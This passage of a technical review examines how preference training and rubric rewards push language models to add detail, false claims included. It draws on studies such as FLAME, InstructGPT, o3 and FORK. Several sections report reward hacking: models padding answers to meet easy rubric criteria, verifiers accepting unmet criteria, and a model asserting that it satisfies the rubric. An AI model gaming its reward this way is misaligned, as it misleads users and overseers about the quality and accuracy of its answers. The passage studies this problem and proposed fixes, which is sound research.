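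The argument starts from the facts that appear only once in the training data. Suppose they make up 20% of the total. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the facts in new text will then be ones that the model has never seen. A calibrated model must therefore produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. It cannot tell which of them are true, and most are false (for each person, there are 364 wrong birthdays and only one right one). Almost all of that 20% will therefore be false. In general,

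$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}$$

This may help explain why added claims are less reliable. Once a model has used the facts that appear often in its training data, it is left with those that appear once or never. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors about the frequent ones.

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer prompts, and counted "I don't know" as a valid response. They also describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know." The theorem allows this because the system is badly calibrated: it says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text.

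Preference training does not aim to reproduce the statistics of real text, so it can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues (2026) write that aligned models should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated. This kind of calibration concerns how often a model produces a statement. A model can lose it and still give accurate confidence estimates.

The other results concern breadth, the range of valid statements that a model can produce. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) treat the valid statements as an unknown set. A learner sees random examples from this set and knows only that the set is on a possibly infinite list of candidates. The learner is consistent if, with enough examples, it produces only new valid statements, and achieves breadth if it can produce all of them. They prove that for most lists of candidates,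 no learner in a large class that includes next-word predictors can achieve both consistency and breadth.

Valid examples do not show where the set of valid statements ends. If a larger and a smaller candidate set both contain all the examples so far, a learner may produce falsehoods if it covers the larger one and miss valid statements if it keeps to the smaller one. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) points out that such limits come from incomplete information and apply to any model architecture.

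More information can remove this limit. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a learner that also sees examples labelled as invalid can be consistent and achieve breadth for any countable list of candidates. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could supply these examples. For factual claims, raters would have to notice errors, and in most preference datasets they miss many.

The conflict also depends on requiring complete coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a result by Kleinberg and Wei for a related setting, where an opponent chooses the order of the examples. In that setting, an algorithm can cover half of the valid set for any countable list, which is the most possible, while making only a finite number of errors. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) reports that the conflict returns if the algorithm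 must also produce the more important statements promptly, although errors can still be rare. Panigrahi and colleagues also constructed uncountable lists for which no amount of hallucination increases the coverage.

Breadth in these theorems refers to everything a model could write, not to the amount of detail in a single answer. A biography does not have to include every true statement about its subject. A model can avoid the conflict by giving up breadth, either by stopping after its reliable claims or by saying that it does not know.

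Stopping also loses some correct answers, because a model cannot perfectly separate the facts it knows from those it does not. In one training set, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers the model did not already know with "I don't know". After training, the model answered only 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Compared with a model that answered every question, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% of the whole test, and correct answers fell from 43% to 36%. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

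## What happened to true and false claims in models trained to be helpful

Most of the experiments on unfamiliar facts trained models only for factual tasks, but the pressure towards detail comes from training a model to be helpful in general. Lin and colleagues trained a model this way in the main FLAME experiment of 2024, and counted correct claims and errors before and after. The two models differ by only one stage of training, so a difference between them is easier to trace to a cause than a difference between two commercial products.

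### One round of preference training on Llama 2 70B

The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, plus 1,630 examples of graded answers so that the model could also score answers. This SFT model then wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each instruction, as the chosen one, with the lowest-scoring, as the rejected one. After dropping ties, they had 18,454 pairs for DPO.

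Under its instructions, the judge gave one point each for being relevant, covering much of the question, usefully answering its basic elements, addressing it directly and comprehensively, and showing expert knowledge. An answer with invented details could get most of these points. The same model wrote and judged the answers, so it probably missed many of its own errors.

The DPO model won 72.9% of comparisons with the SFT model on AlpacaEval. Lin and colleagues then checked the claims in both models' answers to three sets of questions: the 183 biographies, 241 factual questions from AlpacaEval (Alpaca Fact), and 141 questions from FAVA, a collection of knowledge-heavy prompts. Each cell of the table gives the SFT model's figure and then the DPO model's. The third and last rows are calculated from the counts.

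| | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims per answer | 21.1 → 24.6 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 21.2 → 28.1 |
| Errors per answer | 26.8 → 35.0 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 25.8 → 26.8 |
| Share of net added claims that are correct | 30% | 53% | 87% |
| Precision, averaged over answers | 44.7% → 42.3% | 38.6% → 41.6% | 54.4% → 52.9% |
| Precision, from the average counts | 44.1% → 41.3% | 36.5% → 39.8% | 45.1% → 51.2% |

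Correct claims and errors both increased on every set, but the share of additions that were correct varied widely. The biographies gained 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 errors, so about 30% of the net additions were correct. On FAVA, the model gained almost seven correct claims for each extra error. These are net figures, so some of the gain may come from the DPO model replacing wrong claims with correct ones.

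On Alpaca Fact and FAVA, the net additions were more accurate than the claims the SFT model already made, whereas in answers A and B the additions are less accurate. If a correct claim is worth one unit to the reader, the changes to the biographies leave the reader worse off when an error does more than 0.43 units of harm. This threshold is 1.1 units on Alpaca Fact and 6.9 on FAVA.

Differences in subject matter probably explain much of the variation. The biographies cover people at every level of fame, including some about whom the model had learned little. Alpaca Fact includes questions such as how the US states got their names, a topic on which a large model has learned plenty of facts. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation by separating familiar subjects from obscure ones within each set.

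The training improved general helpfulness, as measured by the 72.9% win rate on AlpacaEval, but it also added more errors than facts to biographies. The win rate does not show that the judge preferred the less accurate biographies, because AlpacaEval includes the Alpaca Fact questions but not the 183 biographies.

SFT, like DPO after it, added more errors than correct claims. Given five example biographies to imitate, the pretrained model wrote 15.3 correct claims and 13.5 errors per biography. SFT raised these to 21.1 and 26.8, so about 30% of its net additions were correct, the same share as for DPO. SFT accounts for 13.3 of the 21.5 errors per biography added across the two stages, more than DPO does. The examples may have kept the pretrained model's biographies short, however, so comparing it with SFT is less reliable than comparing SFT with DPO.

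### Two averages that move in opposite directions

On FAVA, precision fell by 1.5 points when averaged over answers, but the average counts of true and false claims imply a rise of 6 points. Both can be right because the first method weights every answer equally, while the second weights every claim equally and so gives more weight to answers with more claims.

Suppose a test has two questions. Before training, the model makes 5 claims on the first question, all correct, and 40 on the second, 10 of them correct. After training, it makes 10 claims on the first, 8 of them correct, and 50 on the second, 20 of them correct.

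| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 5 of 5 (100%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Second answer | 10 of 40 (25%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Precision, averaged over answers | 62.5% | 60% |
| Precision, all claims together | 33% | 47% |

The model has added 13 correct claims and 2 errors, yet its average precision has fallen because a short answer that was entirely correct became slightly less accurate. Something like this must have happened on FAVA, although the published averages do not show which answers changed.

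The first figure better suits a user who asks one question and reads one answer, while the second better suits someone who collects claims from many answers, for example to fill a database. A developer who wants to know what training added needs the counts, since neither kind of precision shows that errors on FAVA hardly rose.

One of Lin and colleagues' examples shows how a few answers can dominate the counts. Asked for famous actors who started their careers on Broadway, the SFT model gave a bare list of names. From about the twenty-fourth entry, nearly all of them were called John, and the list then repeated the same few Johns until it reached the length limit at entry 56. If a checker counts each repetition, this one answer adds dozens of claims to the SFT model's total. Stopping such loops would by itself make the claims that preference training added look more accurate than they were.

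Bare lists may also explain why length grew much faster than the number of claims on Alpaca Fact and FAVA. On Alpaca Fact, the DPO model's answers were 64% longer than the SFT model's but contained only 26% more claims. On FAVA, they were 69% longer but contained only 17% more claims. In the biographies, length and the number of claims each grew by a little under a quarter.

### A famous actor and a forgotten one

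The DPO model answered the Broadway question with a sentence or two about each actor, usually including a debut and a Tony Award count. It correctly credited Al Pacino with two Tonys, but it also credited Meryl Streep with three and Dustin Hoffman with two, and neither has won any. The SFT model listed only names, so its answer could not contain these errors. A reader would probably find the DPO model's answer much more useful, but could not tell which award counts were correct without looking them up.

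Lin and colleagues also compared biographies of Marianne McAndrew, an American actress who played Irene Molloy in the film *Hello, Dolly!*. The SFT model wrote one paragraph. It dated the film to 1964, although it came out in 1969, and said that McAndrew was born in Fort Ord, California. The DPO model wrote a ten-point list that gave a full date of birth, said she was born in Chicago, and dated the film to 1968. It also listed two marriages, the first to the actor and director Richard Benjamin from 1966 to 1967. Benjamin had been married to the actress Paula Prentiss since 1961.

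The marriage shows how a demand for detail can lead a model to add plausible details about an obscure subject. Biographies of actresses often mention a husband, and Benjamin was an actor of the right generation.

For Ji Sung, a South Korean television star, all the models gave detailed and mostly correct answers. The researchers could neither confirm nor rule out a claim about his charity work, so they marked it as unverified rather than false. These examples are only illustrations the researchers chose, but they fit the idea that extra detail does the most harm where the model has few facts to draw on. FLAME's remedy, which added training pairs chosen for factual accuracy, made the answer about McAndrew shorter again.

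### InstructGPT against two different baselines

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) reports figures showing that InstructGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 but more than its own supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Summaries usually give only the comparison with GPT-3 and credit RLHF with the improvement.

| | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with invented information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
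| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

SFT cut the hallucination rate by about four fifths, and RLHF then more than doubled it. The accompanying text compares InstructGPT only with GPT-3, so a reader who skipped the figures could conclude that RLHF caused the improvement. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues gives 21% for InstructGPT instead of 17.2%, possibly because it pools results from models of different sizes. Both rates are well above the SFT model's.

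The increase does not prove that individual claims became less accurate. On tasks with a source text, the contractors gave each output a single yes-or-no label for hallucination, so an output with more claims had more chances to be labeled as hallucinated. If each claim had a 2% risk of being invented, an output with four claims would contain an invention about 8% of the time, and one with nine claims about 17% of the time. Longer outputs alone could therefore produce a change of this size, but so could a greater tendency to invent claims.

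The training labels may also have contributed. Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The contractors recorded a dozen labels for each output, including one for hallucination, but the reward model was trained only on their comparisons of outputs.

In the same set of figures, RLHF doubled the score on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions. The same stage of training looks harmful on one measure of truthfulness and very helpful on another. These results are compatible if contractors spot popular myths more easily than invented details, which seems likely.

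Ouyang and colleagues also told the models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. The RLHF models then tended to give truthful but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods, and did so more reliably than GPT-3. RLHF had evidently not removed their ability to withhold answers. It may have made them less likely to do so by default, but the researchers did not test that.

### Studies that disagree about RLHF

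Two later studies seem to contradict each other. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) found that RLHF made models less truthful. They trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on a public dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies, using SFT on the chosen replies followed by either PPO or DPO. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, presumably relative to the starting accuracy, since the researchers also call the fall slight.

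Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, found that RLHF reduced hallucinations. They trained two models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, and tested each on about 200 questions from each of five domains. GPT-4 split the answers into claims and judged them from its own knowledge. Claims counted as hallucinations only if GPT-4 called them false, not if it could not judge them. Each cell in the table gives the figure before and after RLHF.

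| | Alpaca: answers with any false claim | Alpaca: share of claims that are false | Vicuna: answers with any false claim | Vicuna: share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 75.6% → 67.0% | 30.9% → 28.3% | 72.6% → 70.9% | 27.8% → 25.9% |
| Finance | 73.4% → 70.1% | 29.0% → 28.7% | 73.1% → 70.3% | 25.3% → 23.9% |
| Science | 48.0% → 47.0% | 13.2% → 13.8% | 49.5% → 48.5% | 13.8% → 13.5% |
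| Education | 78.8% → 64.0% | 28.9% → 26.3% | 70.8% → 68.3% | 27.6% → 25.4% |
| Open domain | 65.3% → 55.3% | 29.0% → 25.0% | 64.5% → 53.8% | 30.3% → 25.8% |

Nineteen of the twenty before-and-after comparisons showed an improvement, which would be too many to dismiss as chance if the comparisons were independent.

The exception is the share of false claims in Alpaca's science answers. Li and colleagues report that the answers also became more concise and contained less irrelevant content. For Alpaca, the share of answers with at least one false claim fell by 7.6 points on average, but the share of claims that were false fell by only 1.8 points. Shorter answers would produce that pattern, because an answer with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error even if each claim is almost as likely to be false as before. The researchers do not report the number of correct claims, so some of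 the improvement may have come from giving less detail.

The studies differ mainly in what the reward favoured. For *The Dawn After the Dark*, GPT-4 listed the errors in an answer and rewrote it up to five times until it found none. The reward model then learned to score the corrected version higher. The method is RLHF, but the feedback came from a model's error checks, and an easy way to remove an error is to delete the claim. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, the labels recorded which reply people liked better, for any reason. The first study therefore shows that preference training can reduce errors when the preferences are about errors, but not that ordinary preferences have this effect. GPT-4 also both corrected the training answers and graded the test, so the trained models may have learned to avoid only the errors that GPT-4 detects.

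The tests also differ in whether they can detect the errors that come with extra detail. A multiple-choice test cannot, because the model picks from fixed options and cannot add a claim. In the published version of the FLAME paper, Lin and colleagues gave their models the multiple-choice TruthfulQA and found no significant differences. The SFT model scored 30.8% and the DPO model 30.5%, although the DPO model made eight more errors per biography.

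The studies also use different baselines. The 25% fall in *More RLHF, More Trust?* covers both SFT and preference training, and Li and colleagues attribute most of it to SFT. The effect of PPO and DPO alone is therefore smaller and closer to Lin and colleagues' result.

InstructGPT's higher score on TruthfulQA is harder to reconcile with the fall in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. InstructGPT wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list. Its main version was also much larger, and OpenAI had screened the contractors who labeled its training data and given them detailed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that their smallest RLHF model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored slightly lower on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Size may therefore matter, but no study here varied size, labels and test format separately.

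### Reasoning models: more detail in one case, less in another

Reasoning models offer another way to test whether detail explains errors. Chen and colleagues tested two, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1. Both were less precise on average than their ordinary counterparts, but QwQ 32B made more supported claims and DeepSeek R1 made fewer. The results for the separate test sets help explain why. Factory-Hard and FactBench-Hard contain questions chosen for their difficulty. Each cell gives the figure for the ordinary model, then the reasoning model.

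| | Qwen 2.5 → QwQ: supported claims | Qwen 2.5 → QwQ: precision | V3 → R1: supported claims | V3 → R1: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 33.8 → 42.8 | 73.6% → 56.7% | 43.1 → 42.1 | 75.0% → 65.3% |
| FAVA | 25.2 → 34.0 | 57.8% → 44.3% | 36.6 → 32.2 | 63.0% → 50.8% |
| Alpaca Fact | 27.4 → 36.3 | 65.7% → 53.1% | 35.2 → 30.0 | 66.9% → 55.5% |
| Biographies | 10.1 → 10.7 | 26.5% → 15.5% | 24.0 → 19.0 | 39.8% → 31.8% |
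| Factory-Hard | 8.9 → 8.8 | 22.6% → 13.9% | 10.9 → 8.0 | 22.3% → 14.8% |
| FactBench-Hard | 26.1 → 31.5 | 62.2% → 46.1% | 34.2 → 30.5 | 62.9% → 50.1% |

QwQ gained five to nine supported claims per answer on the four sets where Qwen 2.5 already had a precision above 50%. On biographies and Factory-Hard, where only about a quarter of Qwen 2.5's claims were supported, QwQ gained almost no supported claims. Its precision fell by 9 to 11 points on these two sets, so it must have made many more unsupported claims. This is consistent with a model that keeps adding claims after it has run out of facts. The judge still preferred QwQ's answers on Factory-Hard in 75.7% of comparisons, its highest win rate on any of the sets.

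R1 does not fit that explanation. It made fewer supported claims than V3 and was less precise on all six sets. Chen and colleagues do not report the number of unsupported claims for these models, but dividing supported claims by precision gives a rough total number of claims. By this estimate, V3 made about 56 claims per answer, 25 of them unsupported, and R1 made about 60, 33 of them unsupported. The method is crude, since for Llama-3.1-8B it gives 29 unsupported claims per answer, whereas the researchers counted 22. If the estimates are roughly right, R1 made less than a tenth more claims than V3 but about a third more unsupported ones. Nearly half of the extra unsupported claims would then have replaced supported ones, and the rest would have added to the total.

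The judge still preferred R1 to V3 on every set, and by the widest margin on biographies (60.3%). R1 gave five fewer supported claims per answer than V3 on biographies, so the judge must have preferred its answers there for something other than correct detail.

Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning models hallucinate more because their reinforcement learning is mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, with little attention to factual accuracy. They did not test this by varying the training of QwQ or R1. But when they trained a small reasoning model with a reward that included factual accuracy, its precision rose, so writing out a chain of reasoning does not in itself make a model less accurate.

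### More answers instead of longer ones

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 is often cited as evidence that making more claims leads to more errors. The two tests cited use questions with specific answers, so a model can make more claims by declining fewer questions. The card gives an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each test. If both are shares of all the questions, the remainder is the share on which the model neither answered correctly nor hallucinated, presumably because it declined.

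| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA: remainder | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| PersonQA: correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA: remainder | 37% | 8% | 16% |

On this reading, o1 attempted 63% of the PersonQA questions and o3 attempted 92%. Correct answers rose by 12 percentage points and hallucinations by 17, so about 41% of the net additional answers were right, compared with 75% of the answers o1 gave. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, correct answers rose by 2 points and hallucinations by 7, so about 22% of the net additional answers were right. These calculations depend on how OpenAI defined the two rates, which it does not explain in the card.

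The pattern resembles the FLAME biographies, where the additions were also less accurate than the original claims. But a model that attempts more questions is not necessarily more detailed, and a reward for detail need not be the cause, since a scoring system that gives nothing for "I don't know" would have the same effect. The number of attempts also does not fully explain hallucination. The smaller o4-mini attempted fewer PersonQA questions than o3 but hallucinated on more of them, which OpenAI attributes to small models knowing less about the world.

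### Why released models cannot settle the cause

Two released models usually differ in several stages of training, and often in data and size. OpenAI did not publish results for o3 before and after each stage, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra claims came from pretraining, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, or preference training. The o1 figures come from an updated version of the model and may differ from those at its launch.

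Lin and colleagues compared their own DPO model with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained on its own preference data and released. Llama 2 Chat won 66.2% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, but its biographies averaged more errors than the DPO model's (43.6 against 35.0) and slightly fewer correct claims (23.4 against 24.6). Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that standard training on commercial data can also encourage hallucination. The two models share a pretrained model, but Meta used different example answers, preferences and training procedures, any of which could have caused the additional errors.

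Separating the causes requires starting from one checkpoint and changing one thing. Lin and colleagues came close when they also trained their SFT model on preference pairs chosen only for accuracy. That version made 23.9 errors per biography instead of 35.0, which links much of the increase to what the preferences favoured rather than to DPO itself. However, the two sets of pairs also differed in number and in the questions they covered.

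## Rubric rewards that pay for completeness

Lin and colleagues' model made fewer errors when they chose its preference pairs for accuracy, so a model's error rate depends on what its reward favours. An ordinary reward model returns only a number, which makes it hard to tell what it favours. A rubric reward is easier to inspect because it scores each answer against a written checklist for that question. Developers use rubric rewards in fields such as medicine, for questions whose answers no program can check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports suggesting that Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all involved rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. In the checklists that researchers have examined, most of the points are for including specific content.

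### From checklist to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, usually with a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion has a weight. During training, a second language model, the verifier, reads the policy's answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

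$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The researchers then train the policy on this reward with GRPO.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The most heavily weighted criteria require the right formula and a recommended dose of about 150 milliequivalents. Others give credit for showing the calculation, using the patient's weight and explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. The rubric's one "pitfall" item, a type meant to catch mistakes, deducts a point for failing to mention a risk. An answer that added a false statement about some other drug would lose no points. A science rubric from the same collection has an optional item called "Enhanced Detail", which gives two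 points for further examples or explanation.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model without the pitfall items. Both this model and the one trained with them scored 37.2% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They suspect that a language model is bad at anticipating which mistakes another model will make. HealthBench may also have missed a difference, since it too gives most of its weight to what an answer includes.

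### What a false sentence costs

The following invented rubric is for the question about the scientist. Answer B, the long one, meets every criterion, even though one of its three awards is made up and it gives the wrong year for the move to Paris.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the scientist's main discovery | 5 | met | met |
| States that the scientist was born in Lyon | 3 | met | met |
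| Names the university where the scientist studied | 3 | not met | met |
| Lists at least three awards | 3 | not met | met |
| Gives the year of the move to Paris | 2 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | | **50%** | **100%** |

A verifier that applies the criteria as written gives B full marks, because the last two require only a list and a year. With a stricter criterion, "States that the scientist moved to Paris in 1921", B would lose the last two points, but it would score no worse on that criterion than an answer that gave no year. If the policy has a 60% chance of getting the year right, stating it raises the expected reward by 7.5 percentage points, and even a wild guess cannot lower it. No criterion covers B's other false claims, so they don't lower its score either.

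The obvious fix, adding a criterion such as "Contains no false statements" with a weight of 4, penalizes an answer with many errors no more than an answer with one, because a criterion that is either met or not met can be failed only once. Answer A has one false claim and B has twelve, so both fail it, and their rewards become 40% and 80%.

A rubric reward scores an answer on the criteria it covers, not on its length. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges tested, but only when they covered more criteria. One family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, yet their average scores were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868).

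Any one model, though, can easily cover more by writing more. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), two models were asked for concise, default or detailed answers to clinical cases, and both models' rubric scores rose with length. Some evaluators therefore deduct points for long answers, which can change a ranking considerably. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol score about the same on the hard part of HealthBench before the deduction (38.3 and 38.6) but nine points apart after it (32.0 and 41.2).

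### Verifier errors and gaps in the rubric

A model's rubric score can rise for two reasons even when its answers don't improve. The verifier may mark a criterion as met when it is not, or it may correctly apply an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions, with rubrics from the public RubricHub collection. For each subject, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training. On a sample of answers, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and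 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured verifier error as the share of criteria newly marked as met by the verifier that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred statements that the answer never made, or accepted content that was merely on the same topic. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder failure, in which a model in training increasingly asserted that its answers satisfied the rubric. The judge could give these answers high scores even when they lacked the derivation the question asked for.

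A better verifier cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier against those of the original Qwen model, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On the 432 of 500 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the figures were 86% and 82%, and on 304 of these the judges chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

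The judges without the rubric also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7. Each cell gives the rating before and after training.

| | RubricHub medical questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
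| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The rubrics' weights may explain the decline in overall quality. The researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a safety warning or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require avoiding something, including 3.6% on the claims being correct. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety warnings, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. HealthBench gives less weight to presence (76.1%), and overall quality declined less there. However, the researchers did not train on rubrics with different weights, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused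 the decline.

Two features of the judging may make the result look worse than it is. The judges were told to rate a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer, which partly explains their preference for the original model. The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors: 7 means none, 5 means one or two, and 1 means five or more. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long, so this rating could have fallen even if each claim was as reliable as before.

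As answers to the same question met more presence criteria during training, they tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). Training may therefore have added errors mainly by adding claims, as in the example of the move to Paris.

### Easy points in place of the important one

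*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal with newer models and different judges. Rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage of HealthBench's criteria from 26.6% to 32.1%. But its score fell from 54.1% to 26.0% on a separate set of physician-written criteria that training did not use. These criteria cover whether an answer gets the main decision right, such as stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care. Given only the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

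Before any training, the researchers edited 300 of the model's clinical answers and rescored them, and the problem was already visible in the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Neither of these two effects was detectable, because rewording an answer without changing its meaning also moved the score by about a point.

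They blame the weighted sum, because it lets a model make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting easy extra ones. To test this, they grouped the criteria without changing their wording and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0% to 34.9%, recovering about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% raised it only to 27.1%. How the criteria are combined therefore matters more than length here, but most of the loss remained. The study did not count false claims, and an answer can bury the main advice under statements that are all true.

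Rubric training does not always have this effect. In the same study, appropriateness rose by 16 points for writing tasks. The average answer from a health model in *Health-SCORE* (2026) fell from 683 to 364 tokens after rubric training. The effect seems to depend largely on what the criteria ask for and how easily a model can meet them by adding text.

### FORK: a penalty for unnecessary and false sentences

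In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) first tried to fix this by adding two general criteria to every rubric, one against unnecessary content and one against factual errors. The trained model still beat the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in only 4.3% of comparisons on medical questions, against 3.1% without the extra criteria, and its answers were more than three times as long as the original's. Giving more weight to the existing criteria about things to avoid raised the win rate to 8.5%. As in the invented rubric, an answer can fail each criterion only once, so the criteria do little to restrain long answers.

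Their own method, FORK, judges every sentence:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and drops greetings and headings.
2. It matches each criterion the answer has met to the sentences that helped to meet it. Each criterion has one credit, shared equally among those sentences, so repeating a point three times leaves a third of a credit for each repetition.
3. It sets a threshold for the answer and counts a sentence as necessary if its total credit reaches that threshold.
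4. It separately marks each sentence as correct or not. One false claim makes the whole sentence incorrect.
5. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Recall $R$ is the usual rubric reward.

The final reward combines the two:

$$r_{\text{FORK}} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the importance of recall and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At $\beta = 1$, the formula is the harmonic mean used in F1@K. Suppose each sentence in answers A and B makes one claim, and 5 of A's 10 claims and 10 of B's 40 are both necessary and correct. A has a precision and a recall of 0.5, so its reward is 0.5 for any $\beta$. B has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its reward is 0.40 at $\beta = 1$ but 0.63 at $\beta = 2$. FORK can therefore reverse the ranking of A and B, but only if $\beta$ is small enough.

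The table shows the results at $\beta = 1$. OnlineRubrics is an earlier method that adds new criteria during training. The first five rows are for RubricHub's medical questions, and GPT-5.4 judged all the answers.

| | Original model | Standard rubric reward | OnlineRubrics | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric recall | 22.6% | 35.7% | 38.7% | 32.5% |
| Sentences both necessary and correct | 46.6% | 25.5% | 26.8% | 53.2% |
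| Length in characters | 2,432 | 9,195 | 8,736 | 3,533 |
| Factual correctness (1 to 7) | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.05 | 4.81 |
| Win rate against the original | – | 3.1% | 10.6% | 68.0% |
| Win rate on HealthBench | – | 7.1% | 22.1% | 74.1% |

The paper's summary reports that the win rate on HealthBench rose from 22.1% with the standard reward to 74.1%. According to the results table, 22.1% is the win rate for OnlineRubrics, and the standard reward's was 7.1%. The improvement over the standard reward is therefore larger than the summary states.

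FORK only returned the model's rating for factual correctness to about its level before training, but that is still a good result for answers 45% longer than the original model's. The win rates were measured with the same judging instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, which penalize long, faulty lists. Under different instructions, FORK's win rates were even higher (84.8% and 88.6%).

The reward also depends on a language model's judgement of what is true. FORK does not look up evidence, so the policy can still earn credit for a falsehood that the grader accepts as true. Ryu and colleagues compared the grader they used in training with three stronger models on 40 answers. The correlation was 0.70 for factual correctness but only 0.53 for direct judgements of necessity, so they derived necessity from credits instead. Those credits also come from the rubric, so a true and useful fact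 that the rubric's author did not think of lowers precision as much as a false one, and FORK can discourage good detail along with bad.

### Rubric dropout: hiding criteria during training

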